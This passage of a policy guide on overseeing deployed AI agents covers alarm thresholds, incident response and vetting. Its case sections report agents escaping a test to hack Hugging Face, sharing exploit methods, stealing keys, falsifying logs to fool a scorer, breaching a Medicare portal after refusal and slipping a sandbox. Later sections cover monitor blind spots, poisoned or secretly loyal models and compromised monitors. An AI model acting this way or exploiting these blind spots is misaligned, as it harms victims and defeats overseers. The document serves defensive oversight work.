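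The third row matters most for an agency that cares about sequences of requests. OpenAI can still send an alert about a single request, but it cannot link one request to another. It could see the server agent copy a token and later see a login to Slack without learning that the two are connected. The agency could reconstruct the sequence from its own logs. If a contractor built the agent, the official should ask which interface the agent uses, because two products based on the same model can be monitored very differently.

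OpenAI agrees not to retain some customers' data. An agency with such an agreement may not get a detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped a conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

A developer cannot monitor its model on an isolated network, as Anthropic could not when Claude ran on the Pentagon's systems. A department that runs a closed model on such a network has to do the monitoring itself, and the contract should settle whether its staff may read the full chain of thought and the activations. Without that access, neither the developer nor the department can inspect them.

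An agency that runs an open-weight model can read every token of its reasoning and attach a probe to any layer, but it would have to set up the monitoring itself. It would need to choose a model to judge the logs, collect examples for the probe, test both on its own kind of work and repeat the tests after each update. For an agency without staff to do this, the action log is still the most dependable evidence, because the agency can keep one with any model and it does not depend on the model writing down its intentions.

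## Setting alarm thresholds and acting on alarms

An agency has to decide how suspicious a session must look before the monitor raises an alarm, and how staff will respond. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare harmful sessions are.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose an agency's agents run 200,000 sessions a month and 20 of them are harmful. The monitor scores each session and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more of the harmful sessions, but it also has a higher false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor wrongly flags. With invented but plausible figures, the choice looks like this:

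| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90 percent | 70 percent |
| False-positive rate | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Real alarms | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | About 2,000 | About 200 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.9 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Review time at 15 minutes per alarm | About 504 hours | About 54 hours |

Even at the high threshold, about 14 alarms in 15 are false. The general formula is:

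chance that an alarm is real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When p is as small as one in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real depends far more on f than on d. Raising d from 90 to 100 percent would barely change that chance, but cutting f to a tenth would make it almost ten times as high.

The low threshold catches four more harmful sessions than the high one, but requires about 113 extra hours of review per additional session caught. That time is well spent if one of the four would have wiped the payroll system, but hard to justify if all four would only have misfiled a log. The low threshold needs about three full-time reviewers, and the high one about a third of one person's time.

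The high threshold also makes it easier for reviewers to stay alert. At the low threshold, only one in about 112 alarms is real. If boredom led reviewers to dismiss a quarter of the real ones, the 18 catches would fall to between 13 and 14, and the agency would gain nothing from the 450 extra hours it paid for. If each alarm pauses the agent, the low threshold would also interrupt about 2,000 harmless sessions a month.

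An agency can set different thresholds for different kinds of session. Suppose 2,000 of the sessions involve especially dangerous actions, such as deleting backups, and half of the harmful sessions are among them. If the agency applies the low threshold to those 2,000 and the high one to the rest, it catches 16 harmful sessions with about 59 hours of review. That is two more harmful sessions and five more hours than if it applied the high threshold to every session.

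Grading alarms by severity helps too. If flags occurred at the rates OpenAI's monitor produced for GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding tasks, 200,000 sessions would produce about 125 serious flags, which would take 31 hours to review, and about 27,000 minor ones, which would take 6,800 hours. An agency could review every serious flag and only a sample of the minor ones.

### Adding a second review stage

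A second model can examine each alarm before a person sees it. Suppose it reads the alarms from the low threshold and passes on 90 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Staff then receive about 16 real alarms and 100 false ones, which take 29 hours to review. The agency catches more than it would with the high threshold alone, with about half the human work.

The saving depends on how well the second model recognises false alarms. If it cleared less than about 90 percent of them, review would take longer than the 54 hours needed at the high threshold. A harmless session that looks suspicious to one language model may look suspicious to another for the same reason, so the agency should use real alarms from its own monitor to measure what share of false alarms the second model clears.

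Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, used a similar arrangement to detect the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model separated significant security signals from routine activity, and that connecting those signals revealed the break-in.

The agency can easily count false alarms because somebody reviews them, but it has no record of the harmful sessions that the monitor misses. At the low threshold, two harmful sessions would be among the roughly 198,000 that raised no alarm, and a random check of 1,000 of these would have a 1 percent chance of finding either. The agency therefore has to estimate the detection rate by staging harmful sessions and counting how many the monitor detects.

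### Repeated acts and shared blind spots

A weak monitor can be useful against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If it has a chance q of catching each harmful act, and the acts are independent, then:

chance of at least one alarm in n acts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the monitor has a 30 percent chance of catching each act, it catches at least one of five acts 83 percent of the time and at least one of ten 97 percent of the time. It would probably expose an agent that stole a few files every night, but the agent would commit a little over three thefts on average by the time of the first alarm. If the agent deletes the only backup once, the chance of an alarm is only 30 percent.

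Repetition also multiplies false alarms. If the server agent makes 2,000 requests a night and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, staff will get an average of two false alarms a night, and at least one on 86 percent of nights. A false-positive rate that is tolerable for whole sessions can therefore be too high for single actions.

The 97 percent figure is right only if the monitor's misses are independent of each other. In every row below, the monitor catches 30 percent of acts overall, but the pattern of misses differs between rows. Each agent uses one method throughout.

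| Pattern of detection | One act | Ten acts |
|---|---|---|
| Every act has the same independent 30 percent chance | 30 percent | 97 percent |
| Half the agents use a method with a 50 percent chance per act, and half use one with a 10 percent chance | 30 percent | 83 percent |
| The monitor always catches three methods in ten and never catches the others | 30 percent | 30 percent |

There is good reason to doubt that an AI agent's chance of being detected on one attempt is independent of its earlier attempts. After its long-running internal model got past a scanner that had blocked it, OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system, so a second attempt may be harder to detect than the first.

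Agents can also learn from each other. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes how one agent found a way to extract data and hundreds were using the method within hours.

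If each of those 700 agents had given OpenAI an independent 30 percent chance of detecting the attack, OpenAI would almost certainly have noticed it at once. Instead, it found out about a week later. The agents shared techniques, and the most informative kind of monitoring did not cover their work, so a single gap left hundreds of them undetected.

Counting activity across all agents might sometimes reveal a problem that is invisible in any single session. On 4 July, before the attack, the volume of agent activity overloaded an internal OpenAI service, and the failure led staff to discover that agents had compromised it.

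An agency can test whether a monitor's chance of catching one harmful act is independent of whether it caught the others by staging 40 sequences of ten harmful acts each. If the monitor catches 30 percent of acts and the catches are independent, only about one sequence should pass without an alarm. If 12 do, the misses are clustered, and the agency should look for what those sequences have in common. The test covers only methods the staff thought to include.

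### From the alarm to recovery

Suppose that at two in the morning the monitor flags the server agent for sending personnel records to an unfamiliar address. The response has six steps:

1. **Block or pause.** The system blocks the transfer and pauses the agent. If the agent is halfway through an update, the system completes or reverses it, so that the pause does not leave the mail server unusable.
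2. **Revoke credentials.** Staff cancel the agent's access, stop any sub-agents, delete accounts the agent created and replace every password or key it could have read.
3. **Preserve logs.** They copy the action log, any reasoning text, the affected files and the model's exact version and settings to storage that the agent cannot reach. They do this before rebuilding anything.
4. **Investigate.** They work out what the agent did, what led it to do so, and whether other agents did the same.
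5. **Notify.** They tell the people and organisations affected, even if the investigation is incomplete.
6. **Restore, restrict or retire.** An official decides whether the agent gets its access back.

Security vendors disagree more about who should carry out the first of these steps than about the steps themselves. At a zero trust conference in December, Nitin Pillai of Appgate argued that staff who investigate each alert by hand may be too slow to prevent theft or disruption, MeriTalk reports. His company is developing a switch that automatically quarantines an agent that departs from its normal behaviour. For mission-critical systems, an organisation could keep a person involved in the decision to quarantine, so that false alarms do not shut down essential services.

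The server agent's work can usually wait until morning, so automatic pausing is the better choice. With the high threshold, reviewing 200 false alarms a month for 15 minutes each would pause agents for a total of 50 hours across the agency. An agent that routes emergency calls would need a different rule, such as blocking the suspicious action while the rest of the service continues.

The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the alarm. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it is building a system to end evaluations when paged staff do not respond quickly. The server agent should likewise stay paused if nobody responds to a page.

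Revocation has to cover the keys that can create new credentials. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents stole the key that an internal service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in files the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Cancelling individual tokens would not have prevented this, because the key could be used to sign new ones.

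Logs need protection from the agents they describe. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified entries so that it appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests, mostly meant to mislead an automated scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Greenblatt reports, more narrowly, that the investigators saw no successful retrospective edit of the original transcripts. Investigators should still check transcripts against the action log.

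An investigation takes much longer than the 15-minute review of an alarm. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from its logs. It recommends keeping a model on one's own systems for this work, so that investigators do not have to send sensitive evidence to an outside service, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

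METR wants AI companies to log every such incident and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to conduct these investigations. A customer can rarely investigate the training that led to misconduct, so its contract should require the developer to help.

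The last step should depend on whether staff understand the cause and have tested the repair. If a hostile email caused the transfer and the agency can now filter such emails, it can restore the agent. If the cause is known but nobody can fix it, the agency might let the agent only read logs and suggest repairs. If nobody can explain a serious act, the agency should keep the agent off its servers. Retiring a model can take months, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude, so staff need a way to do the agent's work by hand in the meantime.

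OpenAI plans to specify in advance who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. An agency should do the same, and the person who approves restoration should not be someone whose work is held up until the agent is restored.

### Three OpenAI cases from 2026

Three cases at OpenAI show how long these steps can take. Most of the dates come from the company's own accounts, but documents tabled in the Australian parliament independently record how the government received and handled OpenAI's warning.

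| | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal | Long-running internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time | During limited internal use; OpenAI gives no dates |
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 July, 8 days after the intrusion began | By 12 August, up to 54 days after access | During that use |
| Attribution | 20 July | By 12 August | No delay, since OpenAI was running the model for its own staff |
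| Notification | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after access | Public account on 20 July |
| Containment | Began on 19 July; OpenAI shut down the last copy from the model family on 29 July | Portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after access | Pause, then limited use with more monitoring |

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and on conventional security monitoring.

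That monitoring gave several warnings. On 27 June it alerted staff to agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were leaving each other messages, but those on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July.

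Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. The record supports that judgement. The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, and a lower threshold would not have helped, because staff saw the alert and decided to let the test continue. After 5 July, they closed one route out of the test environment before they understood how the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI admits that leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

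The agents' reasoning was not monitored; at the time, such monitoring covered little research work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) criticises the systems for failing to alert the researchers running the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's responders connected the breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have attributed the attack as quickly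 from its own logs alone.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. It had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Faster containment could still have limited the harm to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from the company's internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

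OpenAI's new limits allow 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 minutes to clear a serious alarm. Under these limits, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before OpenAI's timeline records the theft of the secrets. This assumes someone would have classed the alert as serious, which staff did not do on 27 June.

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on a system it had improved after studying this incident, and a page would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Wijk and colleagues assessed neither the safeguards nor OpenAI's response.

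#### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent had already been refused some of the information it wanted. The agent read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information.

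The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and neither organisation noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from the tabled documents. The portal's access controls blocked some of the agent's requests, but there is no sign that this led anyone to investigate. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

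OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed its warning to a mailbox for public reports of security flaws, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began to validate the report after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

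Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information. He was right to concede this, because a two-line message on 12 August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while both sides checked the details. If the warning had turned out to be wrong, the only harm would have been that some health statistics were temporarily unavailable.

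By comparison, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found evidence of a link. It may have acted faster partly because it classified the events differently. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be reported in publications, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. This does not fully excuse the delay over Medicare, because the Hugging Face incident had already happened by August.

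Long reporting delays are common elsewhere too. A federal audit found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches (71 percent) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is inexact because Services Australia was notifying a regulator, while OpenAI was notifying the organisation it had harmed, which needed the warning to protect itself.

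In early September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour after outside researchers revealed another episode that the company had not made public. OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An email in the tabled documents cites news reports that the framework's deadlines are six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have fallen on 28 August, nearly two weeks before Services Australia heard anything.

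A government agency can put such a deadline in the contract instead of waiting for developers to follow one. It should also name a contact who answers at any hour, so that a report sent at the weekend is not left unread.

#### The long-running internal model

The third case went better, mainly because OpenAI had allowed only limited, monitored use of the model from the start. Its controls on individual actions missed harmful sequences of steps, but staff noticed the failures and suspended the model until they had built better safeguards.

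Some effects of the model's actions outlasted the pause. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it.

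OpenAI notes that when it replayed past failures to test the new monitor, the model did not necessarily repeat the misconduct, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. In some replays, the monitor may therefore have had nothing to catch. Repeating each case several times and counting only the runs where the misconduct occurred would give a better estimate of how often the monitor catches it.

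OpenAI set the first version of the monitor to interrupt the model readily, and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary stops. Starting strict and loosening later is sensible, because an agency learns how many false alarms it can tolerate while the model still has limited access. Users can let a session continue if they judge the alarm false. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access, but this is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions.

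### Changes that require fresh vetting

The agency's earlier tests apply to a particular model with particular instructions, tools and access. In comments collected by Scimex, a science news service, one expert on the Hugging Face incident warns that a system may behave very differently if someone changes its tools, access, time or safeguards. Each of the following events should therefore trigger new checks:

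| Event | Why earlier evidence may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model's behaviour and its internal activity may both have changed | File checks, the behavioural audit, and tests of the monitor and any probe |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | New data may have introduced a fault or a backdoor | Training records for the new data, and a comparison with the model before the change |
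| New tools or connected services | The agent can do things that nobody tested | The access inventory, and scenarios that use the new tool |
| Wider access | The worst possible harm is greater | Official approval and alarm thresholds |
| Longer runs or more reasoning | The model has more chances to misbehave | Long scenarios, including tasks it cannot complete |
| New instructions, safeguards or monitor | The tests measured the old combination | Staged attacks and replays of past failures |
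| A serious incident | The earlier checks missed something | Tests built from the incident |

OpenAI's experiments after the July incident show that instructions and surrounding software can greatly affect how a model behaves. When the company ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, but if they hold up, a contractor who replaces the standard instructions with its own could undo much of the safety that the agency measured, without changing the model.

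OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised message board. Raising the reasoning setting can also make an agent easier to monitor, so an agency that changes the setting should test how this affects both misconduct and monitoring.

Impossible tasks were also a major factor. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 problems (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The server agent will also face tasks it cannot complete, such as installing an update whose file no longer exists or unlocking an account it cannot unlock. Its tests should include some of these, and the agent should pass if it stops and reports the obstacle.

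OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and that training for this skill kept its long-running model within its limits for longer. A model that obeys a restriction in a ten-minute test may therefore stop following it after ten hours of maintenance.

Wider access needs its own approval even if the model is unchanged. Gleb Tsipursky, the consultant who proposed the authority statement, argues in FedScoop that officials should approve each increase in an agent's authority as deliberately as they approve access to sensitive systems. If the server agent gets access to one more folder each week for a year, no single request looks serious, so the agency should also compare the agent's current access with the original grant at fixed intervals.

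A full audit after every software patch would cost too much, and staff would soon find ways around it. For minor changes, the agency could rerun an automated set of staged attacks and past failures, and order a full audit only if the results change. Running the same set every week might also reveal updates the vendor did not announce.

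## Deciding how much to rely on provenance and how much on monitoring

The official deciding on the server agent has a limited budget. Build records, audits, log-reading models and reviewers on call at night all cost money, and each misses some problems. Specialists disagree about which to strengthen first, mainly because they worry about different ways an AI system could go wrong.

### The case for continuous monitoring

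Pistillo and colleagues want the government to treat a model's reliability as a "continuously validated operational condition" rather than settle it once at purchase. The best argument for this is that an audit does not cover later updates to the model or hostile emails it receives afterwards. Monitoring can catch misconduct that results from either, and an agency can start logging an agent's actions without the developer's help.

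The memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network makes three recommendations:

1. Test each model adversarially in the setting where the agency will use it, to learn what harm it could do with its access and how inclined it is to do it.
2. Monitor the model continuously, and promptly report and block any misaligned action it attempts.
3. Keep strengthening the controls on the model, so that one that gets past the tests and the monitor still cannot damage national security.

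Pistillo and colleagues would add rules like those for staff with security clearances. The government would define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how staff should contain it, revoke its authority and review the case. For the server agent, the list might include using a credential issued to someone else. Written grounds for disqualification would help whoever receives an alarm at night. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about agents scanning the internal network and decided to let the test continue.

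None of the three recommendations concerns how the developer trained the model. This omission matters if a disloyal model can wait before acting. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on planted loyalties, predicts that such a model would do best to behave well for a long time and act only once it had enough leverage. The prediction concerns systems more capable than today's, but if it is right, a disloyal model could produce the same year of clean logs as a loyal one. Monitoring might then raise its first alarm only when the model deletes the last backup. The third recommendation partly addresses this problem, because limits on access work even when monitoring detects nothing.

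### The case for securing the training

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, work out how its data filters operate and fill public code repositories with text that gets past them. The company's coding agent learns to write subtle security flaws, but only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that its flaw rate stays within the normal range for AI-written code. The company finds out nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, so every system updated in those months is suspect. The owners of those systems rewrite years of work because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code.

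Although the scenario is invented, small differences in behaviour are hard to detect in practice. Suppose an ordinary coding agent writes an exploitable flaw in 2.0 percent of its changes and a poisoned one does so in 2.2 percent. Reviewers would have to examine about 40,000 changes, and find every flaw in them, for an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. Responding faster after a late discovery would not undo the damage, because the flaws would already be in the code.

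*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, adds that public scrutiny and market pressure may correct a loyalty that a developer discloses. A secret loyalty is designed to escape both, so it needs technical defences.

Forethought considers audits and protection against model swaps a temporary measure at most, until developers also track all their training data. Its January 2026 note also guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day. Results that Lamerton and Roger published a few months later suggest that this guess was too optimistic, at least when auditors do not know whom the model favours. If so, the temporary measure is weaker than the note assumed.

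Even from good training records, an inspector can learn little about unintended aims. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a model's motive from its content. A bias towards one person can arise by accident, even if it looks like sabotage. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, who runs the company. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If that is true, an inspector with the complete training record would have found no evidence of sabotage.

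Training records also cannot show what a hostile email will make a sound model do next month. Banerjee and Aarne accept that nobody may ever be certain a model is uncompromised, so one of their four defences combines monitoring, isolation and limited autonomy. They call it the least developed of the four. The two camps therefore disagree more about which measures to improve first than about which to have.

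### Combining the two

Martin and Mercer also support combining the two, based on experience with human insiders. Their principle that prevention is better than cure favours checks before access, while their principle that insider risk keeps changing as attackers adapt favours checks during access. They also regard insider risk as a problem of the whole system, which no single process or technology can solve. This advice is sensible, but an official with a fixed budget cannot use it to work out how much to spend on each.

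Supplier vetting can also be continuous. On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, S. 5601, that would make large AI contractors report to the Pentagon on staff vetting, access controls and protection against tampering with their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), contractors would recertify this information at least every 90 days and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill covers companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

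Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill pairs these duties with guidance that contractors could ignore. The bill was still a proposal in October. Even if it became law, it would give the Pentagon suppliers' own statements about their security, which are weaker evidence than an inspection. The 72-hour rule is more valuable because a break-in at the company that trained an agent can make an old build record worthless, and at present an agency might learn of the break-in from the news.

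### When the model and its monitor fail together

The monitor that reads the server agent's logs is often a language model too, so the agency needs to know who trained it and how. Researchers have planted hidden weaknesses in safety classifiers that were hard to find by attacking the classifiers in tests. If one supplier provides both the agent and the monitor, an attacker inside that supplier could tamper with both so that the monitor ignores the conduct it was meant to catch. The agent's vetting and clean record would then be weak evidence that it was safe. Forethought warns that a hidden password in a model could also let an attacker take over the monitoring models that might report the attack.

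Models can also miss the same things without any attacker, and then a second monitor adds little. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on judging what their teammates knew or would do, and found that copies of one model failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of this came from cases that were hard for every copy, which alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as under independence. Copies of some of the more accurate models also shared errors specific to that model. Mixing different models removed these model-specific shared errors but not the effect of the hard cases.

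Buying the monitor from another company helps, but less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more accurate. An agency that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two with similar blind spots. Both studies measured wrong answers to test questions, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to missed sabotage.

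Planted loyalties are a more favourable case. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading developer, so models from several companies could check each other's work. Martin and Mercer recommend this too, and compare it to relying on colleagues to notice a disloyal employee. According to the essay, the method fails if one attacker does reach every developer, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other model can check its work. The author thinks the second is more likely than not.

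No developer has solved the problem of unintended misalignment, so models across the industry may share it. If so, a second supplier protects better against sabotage than against a fault that every developer's training methods produce.

Monitors also fail together when they rely on the same evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested 12 small models that approved or blocked payments. The models came from four families, and in each family one model read the invoice, one read the company's vendor record and one read the supplier's portal. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved worked through one of these sources and fooled only the models that read that source.

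Attackers could also make the small models block correct payments by planting a false warning in the paying agent's note, which all the models read. Zanolini therefore compared two ways of combining the models' verdicts. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent of correct payments. A rule that required approval from models reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9 percent and was equally safe against fraud.

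The source-counting rule failed against one planted note. With the note in place, only models that read a single source would approve, and no rule for combining the 12 verdicts could both stop every fraud and let every correct payment through. Adding a simple program that compared the payment's fields with the records solved this for the attacks in the study, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

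When the server agent asks to delete a backup because a disk is full, this suggests that each check should use different evidence. Three models that all read the agent's explanation are little better than one. It would be better if one model read the disk's own measurements, another read the backup catalogue, and a fixed rule confirmed that a newer copy existed. The result is limited here because Zanolini's monitors were honest models that attackers fooled, not models trained to be disloyal. The study also excludes actions that match every record but should not happen at all, and a disloyal agent with a plausible maintenance task could propose one of those.

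### A worked example

The choice between the two approaches can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent is disloyal and attempts something serious, a 30 percent chance that monitoring then fails to stop it, and a loss of $100 million if it succeeds:

expected loss = chance of disloyalty × chance that monitoring fails × loss

The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.30 × $100 million, or $300,000. Halving either probability would reduce it to $150,000, so the agency should choose whichever is cheaper to halve.

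That changes if the two checks can fail together. Suppose that in 20 percent of cases, the attacker behind a disloyal model has also compromised its monitor, and that a compromised monitor never stops the model. The chance that monitoring fails against a disloyal model becomes 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30), or 44 percent, and the expected loss rises to $0.44 million.

| Change | Expected loss with a sound monitor | Expected loss if 20 percent of disloyal models come with a compromised monitor |
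|---|---|---|
| None | $0.30 million | $0.44 million |
| Halve the ordinary monitoring failure rate | $0.15 million | $0.32 million |
| Halve the chance of disloyalty | $0.15 million | $0.22 million |
| Halve both | $0.075 million | $0.16 million |

Improving ordinary monitoring doesn't reduce the loss from compromised monitors, so even an otherwise perfect monitor would leave an expected loss of $0.20 million. The agency could reduce that loss by buying the monitor from an unrelated supplier. If this cut the share of compromised monitors from 20 to 2 percent, the total expected loss would fall to about $0.31 million. That is slightly better than the result of halving the ordinary failure rate, and changing supplier is quite possibly cheaper.

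Training records mainly address planted behaviour, so improving provenance won't necessarily halve the chance of disloyalty. Suppose only a quarter of disloyal models were planted. With sound monitors, eliminating all the planted models would reduce the expected loss from $0.30 million to $0.225 million, a smaller reduction than halving the monitoring failure rate would give. But planted models are also likely to come with compromised monitors. If all the compromised monitors belong to planted models, eliminating those models reduces the expected loss from $0.44 million to $0.225 million, nearly half. Provenance is therefore most valuable where one attacker could reach both the model and its monitor.

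The calculation also leaves out sound agents that an attacker hijacks after deployment. If there were a 2 percent chance of a serious hijacking attempt that only monitoring could stop, and monitoring failed 30 percent of the time, the expected loss would rise by $0.60 million. No training record would reduce that loss much, though testing the model's resistance to hijacking might.

Agencies also have a good reason to demand provenance jointly: a developer secures its training once for all its customers, whereas each customer has to monitor its own agents. In the example with compromised monitors, halving the chance of disloyalty saves one agency $0.22 million, which would not cover much work on a frontier training run. If 50 agencies used the same model in the same way, the same reduction would save them $11 million in total.

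All these inputs are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to estimate. If the chance of disloyalty were between 0.1 and 5 percent, the $0.44 million could be between $0.044 million and $2.2 million. Whatever the exact figures, if some disloyal models come with compromised monitors, halving the chance of disloyalty saves more than halving the ordinary failure rate, though which is the better purchase still depends on what each costs.

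### Three requests for access

A team of analysts wants a read-only research assistant that searches unclassified reports and writes summaries. It cannot change files, send messages or make web requests. Its worst likely failure is a misleading summary that leads to a bad decision, costing perhaps $1 million. With a 1 percent chance of disloyalty and a 50 percent chance that nobody notices, the expected loss is $5,000, which does not justify an expensive audit.

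The official should approve this request after ordinary vetting of the supplier. Logging actions would reveal little, because any harm would be in the text. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts relying on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary, but they consider consistent bias the easiest kind of subversion to detect, since testers can ask about the same subject repeatedly. Analysts could ask another developer's model a sample of their questions and check the original reports wherever the answers differ. The approval should lapse if someone connects the assistant to more sensitive collections.

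**A coding agent with production access.** An agency wants an AI agent to write and release code for its live benefits system. The risk of sudden harm, like the deletion at PocketOS, calls for limits on access. The agent can write and test changes, but a separate system should release them only after a person approves. Staff should also be able to restore the previous version.

Slow harm from subtle flaws is harder to stop, so a 30 percent failure rate for monitoring is probably optimistic. If the rate is 80 percent, the expected loss is $0.80 million, assuming a sound monitor and the other figures from the worked example. Provenance is worth paying for in this case, including a signed build record, an outside inspection of the supplier's data controls and notice of every update. A model from another developer should review the code, along with conventional scanning software, which comments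 in the code cannot influence.

The agency should also record which model version wrote each change. If the supplier announced nine months later that an attacker had poisoned that version, staff would know which changes to check. This would help little in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, where the agent wrote almost all the code, but an agency whose agent wrote a tenth of the code could check that tenth first. The official can approve the request in stages, starting with parts of the system whose failure would not stop payments.

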